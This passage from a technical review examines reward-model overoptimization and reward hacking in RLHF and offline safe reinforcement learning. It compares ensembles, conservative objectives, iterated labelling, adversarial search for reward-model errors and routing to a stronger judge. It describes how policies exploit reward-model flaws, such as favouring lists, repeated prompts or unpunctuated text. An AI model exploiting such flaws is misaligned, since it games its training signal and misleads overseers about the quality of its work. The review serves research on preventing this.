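where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ the reward model's error. If the two vary equally, the share is 71%. The best of 16 candidates is about 1.77 standard deviations above average and plain best-of-n finds one 1.25 above. With 512 candidates, the figures are 3.04 and 2.15. The theorem therefore explains why caution can find better answers, but not the fall in accuracy that it prevented in the experiments. It also requires training data without the irrelevant features, whereas in the experiments the same policy wrote both the training answers and the candidates.

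### Reward and cost on the DSRL tasks

Researchers usually compare control methods on DSRL, a collection of logs and tasks for offline safe reinforcement learning that Liu and others released in 2023. Hu and colleagues tested QPT, their transformer-based method, on 38 DSRL tasks and reran earlier methods on the same tasks with a cost limit of 10. Costs in the table are multiples of that limit. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the worst recorded run and 1 is the best.

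| Method | Tasks within limit | Cost, 21 robot tasks | Reward, 21 robot tasks | Reward, 9 driving tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 14 | 6.45 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| BCQ-Lag | 15 | 6.70 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| CDT | 23 | 2.73 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| CPQ | 27 | 3.45 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Copying safe runs | 37 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| FISOR (2024) | 33 | 2.01 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| CAPS (2025) | 25 | 1.27 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
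| QPT (2026) | 38 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The first five rows show methods from 2023 or earlier. BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to an offline algorithm, COptiDICE reweights the recorded steps, and CDT is a transformer that takes a target cost as input. All three often exceeded the limit, in the worst case by a factor of 57.

The same conservative objective can be far too cautious on one task and far too permissive on another. CPQ, which raises the cost of unfamiliar actions, stayed within the cost limit on every driving task because it barely drove, and its average reward on those tasks was below that of the worst recorded run. On one task where a car must press buttons, its cost was 12.5 times the limit.

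Copying only the safe runs, which needs no cost critic, met the limit on 37 tasks. Chemingui and colleagues saw the same approach fail on seven of eight tasks, but their limit was 5 instead of 10, and Hu and colleagues chose each method's configuration after measuring its cost. QPT's reward was roughly twice that of copying on the driving tasks, but only 0.06 higher on the robot tasks.

An experiment on a one-legged hopping robot shows more directly that a cost penalty can reduce reward. When Hu and colleagues added only the cost critic's penalty to QPT's training, the robot's cost fell from 0.65 to 0.22 times the limit, but its reward fell from 0.54 to 0.15. When they also added the reward critic's term, the reward rose to 0.69 and the cost was 0.51 times the limit.

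### Combining an ensemble with behaviour regularization

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in a method called DRCORL, described in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. DRCORL computes the upper bound $\mu + k\sigma$ from several cost critics, and a term in its training loss raises the estimated cost of the policy's own actions. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour.

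DRCORL represents the logged behaviour with a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The model can capture logs that mix several ways of acting, but it needs ten or more steps to generate each action. DRCORL therefore uses it only during training, to guide a simpler and faster policy.

DRCORL chooses each update by comparing the upper bound with the limit. If the bound is well below the limit, the update increases reward, and if it is well above, the update reduces cost. In between, DRCORL removes the part of each direction that works against the other, then averages the results. For example, if the reward update is $(1, 0)$ and the cost update is $(-1, 1)$, removing the conflicting parts leaves $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average, $(0.25, 0.75)$, improves both reward and cost for a small enough step.

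Guo and colleagues tested DRCORL on four DSRL tasks in which a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. DRCORL stayed within the cost limit of 10 on all four, with rewards from 0.68 to 0.88. Each of the six other methods exceeded the cost limit on at least one task. CPQ exceeded it on only one, but its rewards on two others were −1.01 and 0.08.

The main ablations don't show which part of DRCORL produced its results, or how much combining the ensemble bound with the behaviour penalty helped, because neither ablation removed the bound or the penalty. One set the cost limit to 10, 20 and 30, and the policy met all three limits. The other compared three schedules for relaxing the KL penalty during training. The best schedule made the inverse of the penalty weight grow with the square root of the number of passes.

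Guo and colleagues' theoretical bound can also be too loose to settle the question. They prove that the policy's cost exceeds that of the recorded behaviour by at most a term proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the KL divergence between the two. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and costs of at most 1 per step, that term is at least 1,414, although the total discounted cost can't exceed 100.

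### What a fair comparison requires

The same method can pass or fail depending on who runs it. Guo et al. and Hu et al. both tested CDT on the four running tasks with a cost limit of 10. The table shows CDT's reward, followed in brackets by its cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Task | Guo and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 (6.04) | 0.98 (0.94) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.48 (3.65) | 1.01 (0.28) |
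| Hopper | 0.21 (1.12) | 0.76 (0.97) |
| Walker2d | 0.73 (1.95) | 0.83 (0.97) |

CDT broke the limit on every task in Guo and colleagues' paper, which used its default settings without tuning, but met the limit on every task in Hu and colleagues' paper, which reported the best configuration they found. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, copying only the safe runs also met the limit on all four tasks, and it earned more than DRCORL's published reward on three of them. DRCORL's own results table includes a policy that copies the whole log, but not one that copies only the safe runs.

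Tuning every method equally doesn't make a comparison fair if the tuning uses the true score. Constrained PPO, one of the methods compared with BSPO, stops pushing the learned reward above a threshold. Dai and colleagues set that threshold by training several policies and noting when the gold score began to fall, which a developer without a gold model can't do. Even then, the gold score kept changing while the learned score stayed at the threshold. Choosing the best weight for caution also requires knowing which answers are correct. A fair test would choose each method's penalty on one set of trusted labels and report results on another.

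The two approaches should also use the same compute. Four reward models of 2.7 billion parameters take four times as much memory as BSPO's single model, so that comparison favoured the ensemble. Comparing four models of 774 million parameters with one of 2.7 billion would be nearly even.

Policies also need to be compared at the same KL divergence, not only after the same number of steps. A heavily penalised policy may look robust at step 158 because it has hardly changed, and then overoptimise later. Plotting true quality against divergence for several penalty weights distinguishes slow training from resistance to exploitation.

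Finally, the evaluator should be independent of the training labels. BSPO's main experiment did not meet this condition because it used the same gold model for labelling and judging, as did Coste and colleagues' experiment. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by checking answers against known solutions.

### Where each approach has the advantage

This example has three answers, each with a true quality of 1, and four reward models. The support rule here uses the fourth model's score and rejects any answer with an unsupported token.

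| Answer | Scores | Minimum | Support rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, overrated by all | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | Reject | Reject |
| Familiar, overrated by all | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An ensemble has the advantage when its individual models have learned different mistakes from noisy labels or small datasets. The policy can exploit such mistakes with text similar to the training data, so a penalty for unfamiliar text won't stop it. Changing how the ensemble combines its scores may add little, since Afrin and Shihab found that none of the rules they compared was clearly best.

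A conservative objective works better in the second case, when optimisation takes the policy far from the data and the reward models all extrapolate in the same way. It also suits developers who have the resources to train only one reward model. Its weakness is that it can reject good answers because they are unfamiliar or, in control, safe actions because they are missing from the data.

Combining the two approaches should help most when a policy can exploit both kinds of error. Coste and colleagues' result with a small KL penalty fits this, as does the extra loss term that Ghasemipour and colleagues needed when a log contained only expert behaviour. No combination of the two rules lowers the score in the third row, because the answer resembles the training data and every model gives it a similar score.

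## Whether outside evidence can correct a shared error

When every reward model in an ensemble overrates a familiar answer, lowering that answer's score requires information from outside the models. This follows from Afrin and Shihab's proof that an ensemble's scores can't reveal an error all its members share, and it is the main argument against relying only on caution based on those scores. Hahami and colleagues favour pessimism but accept that a pessimistic reward is only as informative as the reward distribution it is based on.

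In control tasks, a verbal description of the constraint gave PROCO some of the missing information. For language models, that information has to come from new labels, a stronger judge or an independent measure of quality.

### Labelling what the policy now writes

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how far this delays overoptimization in a small setup. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a new proxy was trained on the gold model's labels, and PPO ran for 6,000 steps.

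In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference model each time kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every configuration. Gao and colleagues estimate that the benefit of $k$ rounds grows with $\log k$, which also implies shrinking gains. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while going from three to four adds 0.29.

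Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. By the fourth round that meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so some of the gain came from having more data. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy. The amount of data was the same, so this gain probably came from labelling newer answers.

Each new proxy's scores matched the gold model's more closely until the policy reached the kind of answers in the latest labels, then diverged again as training continued. A badly overoptimized policy was also hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting avoids this but discards the previous round's progress.

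The four rounds took only about 35 hours of computation on one A100 processor, but the labels were simulated. With human labellers, the 4,000 comparisons would be a larger part of the cost.

New labels can correct a shared error only if they include the right comparisons. Suppose people don't care whether an answer is a list, but every reward model overrates lists. Only comparing a list with a paragraph can expose the error. If half of the policy's answers are lists, about 500 of 1,000 random pairs contain one of each. If 95% are lists, only about 95 pairs do. Developers could avoid this shortage by pairing some of the policy's answers with the reference model's.

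New labels can correct an error the reward models share only if the labellers don't make the same error. In Gleave and Irving's example, hurried labellers preferred copied text, and another round of their labels would have rewarded copying again. Wolf and colleagues' experiment can't show this problem because it uses the same gold model to label the data and evaluate the results.

Several methods published in 2026 update the reward model during training instead of between rounds. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model on new simulated choices and updating the policy. It reports that the performance of earlier online algorithms eventually collapsed and that a small change to the policy's update rule prevented this, so fresh labels alone were evidently not enough to keep training stable. *CoRe* (2026) continually refits the reward model for a video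 generator on the generator's current samples, and criticises ensembles and limits on optimisation for leaving the reward model itself fixed.

Training on new outputs doesn't necessarily add new judgements, though. The method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's own outputs by self-supervision. This may help the reward model adapt to a new style of answer, but if it already overrates lists, its own scores provide no evidence of that error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

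### Searching for answers that fool one model

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model to write answers that one reward model likes and another dislikes. With $R_1$ for the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ for the score from the second one, both standardised, the attacker's reward is

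$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of the starting policy's answers to the prompt. Answers below this threshold always earn less than answers above it. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12.

The method, Adv-RM, keeps the answers with an unusually large gap between the two scores. It pairs each with an ordinary answer that scores above average and labels the ordinary one as better, so it needs no human labels. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat the search. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

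Adv-RM exposed flaws even in very large reward models. Human annotators confirmed that the attack succeeded in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. The 27-billion model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation.

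In tests with 8-billion-parameter reward models, policies trained against the retrained version kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with conventional training. In the synthetic version of the test, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later decline. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. The whole procedure took 672 A100-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

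The search can't find shared errors because its reward penalizes them. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that fools only the first model might score 1 and −2, for a reward of $1 + 20 = 21$. An answer that fools both might score 3 and 3, for a reward of $3 - 30 = -27$. Lowering $\lambda$ isn't an easy fix, because giving both models equal weight in the synthetic test cut the strict success rate from 93% to 16%. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss an answer that all the reward models wrongly score highly.

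The second model's score also replaces a human label, so its errors can enter the training data. If it scores a good but unusual answer too low, Adv-RM trains the first model to do the same. The human checks suggest this risk is real, since about a fifth of the attacks on the largest model failed.

The paper does support using extreme disagreement between the reward models as a sign of a bad answer. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Penalising small disagreements during training may therefore mostly add noise.

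### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A large language model that reasons before giving a verdict is often more accurate than a reward model, but it is too slow to judge every answer during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore use the judge only for pairs of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model compares two answers directly and measures how far the pair lies from its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, picks the better answer or declares a tie. Otherwise, they use the reward model's verdict.

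The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with 11,943 comparisons. Its hard pairs check whether a model can see past a misleading style.

| Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | Hard pairs, most uncertain sent | Time, most uncertain sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 9 minutes |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 49.2% | 19 minutes |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 56.9% | 37 minutes |
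| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 50 minutes |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 94 minutes |

Sending the judge the most uncertain 44% of pairs captured 69% of the accuracy it could add. Choosing pairs by uncertainty therefore worked much better than choosing them at random, unlike in Gleave and Irving's experiment on selecting pairs to label.

When only the pairs a reward model is uncertain about go to a judge, the judge can't correct the model's confident errors. On RM-Bench, sending 44% of all pairs to the judge scored within 0.4 points of sending every pair on the easy pairs, but 13.6 points lower on the hard pairs. The reward model alone did worse than chance on the hard pairs, so its errors there were systematic, and its estimated uncertainty was often low when it made them.

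This gap could grow during training. If lists are common in the preference data, a list looks familiar and keeps the reward model's inflated score. The policy then gains more from exploiting familiar errors than unfamiliar ones that the judge would catch. Afrin and Shihab make a similar objection to discarding cases on which evaluators disagree, since that can remove difficult cases and keep confidently wrong ones.

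Xu and colleagues trained policies with this system on about 20,000 prompts. When the system sent 18% of pairs to the judge, the policy's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests was 29.8%. The win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 28.5% when a similar number of random pairs went to the judge. These differences are small, and final win rates don't show whether routing delays overoptimization.

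Sending the judge a random sample of confident cases would partly fix this. If 2% of confident cases are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The judge must still recognise the error, and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 21% of the hard pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest also sending the most uncertain cases to people and using their verdicts to retrain the reward model, but confident cases would need the same treatment.

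### Measuring shared error with two anchors

Before correcting a shared error, a developer may want to know how large it is. This requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. The difficulty, as with the Llama-based reference for their four reward models, is that an anchor's own errors look like shared ones. Let $z$ be the error in the ensemble's average score for an answer, and let $\eta_1$ be the anchor's error. Subtracting the anchor's score from the ensemble's leaves $z - \eta_1$. If the two errors are unrelated,

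$$\mathrm{Var}(z - \eta_1) = \mathrm{Var}(z) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta_1).$$

A second anchor with error $\eta_2$ removes the added variance. Expanding the covariance of the two differences gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z - \eta_1,\ z - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(z) - \mathrm{Cov}(z, \eta_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1, z) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1, \eta_2),$$

and the last three terms are zero if all the errors are unrelated. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and an anchor noise variance of 1, one anchor gave an estimate of 1.626 and two gave 0.623.

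The method fails in the most worrying case, when the ensemble and both anchors share a bias. Suppose they all overrate long answers by the same amount. That amount cancels in both differences, so the estimate leaves it out. If this bias accounts for 0.5 of the 0.625, the estimated variance would be only 0.125. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, instead of two related language models.

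They also turn the estimate into a certificate, which bounds how much the ensemble overrates the answer it selects. For each of $m$ prompts, they take two answers and compare the differences between their scores, which cancels any offset specific to the prompt. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) \le \hat v + C_1 C_2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\hat v$ is the two-anchor estimate and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the largest possible differences, both 2 here.

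Afrin and Shihab tried this on school mathematics problems, with exact correctness as one anchor and a Llama-based reward model as the other. They used 80 pairs of answers and set $\delta$ to 0.025. The median estimate was 0.017, but the correction for the small sample was 0.61, so the upper bound was about 37 times the estimate. In all 855 combinations of reward models, selection rules and numbers of candidates, the certificate was valid but uninformative, because its bound on the error was no tighter than the limit already set by the scoring scale.

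Shrinking the correction to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, and even that wouldn't be enough for a useful certificate at these settings. The final bound is

$$\sqrt{2v\log(K/\delta)} + \frac{c}{3}\log(K/\delta),$$

where $v$ is the upper bound on the variance, $K$ is the number of candidates and $c$ is the largest possible error. With $K = 32$ and $c = 2$, the second term alone is 4.8, and no amount of data reduces it. A tighter version in the same paper also stays at the maximum of 2.

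Finding suitable anchors is even harder for open-ended text. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned anchors, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, using answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The anchors' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures of the same quality should correlate positively if their errors are unrelated to each other and to quality, so at least one of those conditions probably fails. On open-ended prompts, the ensemble's choice also fell short of the best candidate by 4.0 points according to one anchor and 7.3 according to the other. The two-anchor method has therefore worked only in simulation so far, and developers need it most for open-ended text, which has no exact checker.

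### Caution between rounds of labels

Advocates of ensembles and conservative objectives can accept these limits and still reply that outside labels are scarce. Coste and colleagues start from the point that a reward model saves developers from having to ask people about every output. Xu and colleagues' fairly small training run involved about 117,000 comparisons, 17 times the 6,766 labelled pairs used to train their reward model. Something has to score the remaining answers, and these methods can limit the damage until the next labels arrive.

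Wolf and colleagues' results support this reply, because a policy that overoptimizes badly between rounds may not recover even with a better reward model. Their KL weight was only 0.0001, a hundredth of the weight that Coste and colleagues needed alongside a conservative ensemble, so it constrained their policies only weakly. They also tried using the minimum score across the reward models from all rounds so far as the reward. With 160-million-parameter reward models, by the fourth round this performed nearly as well as retraining on all the labels, though it requires running every reward model during training.

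Taking the minimum score across the ensemble doesn't slow an exploit that every reward model overrates, but a stronger KL penalty can. If the models all overrate lists, for example, and the penalty keeps the policy from answering mostly in lists, more of the next comparisons can expose the error.
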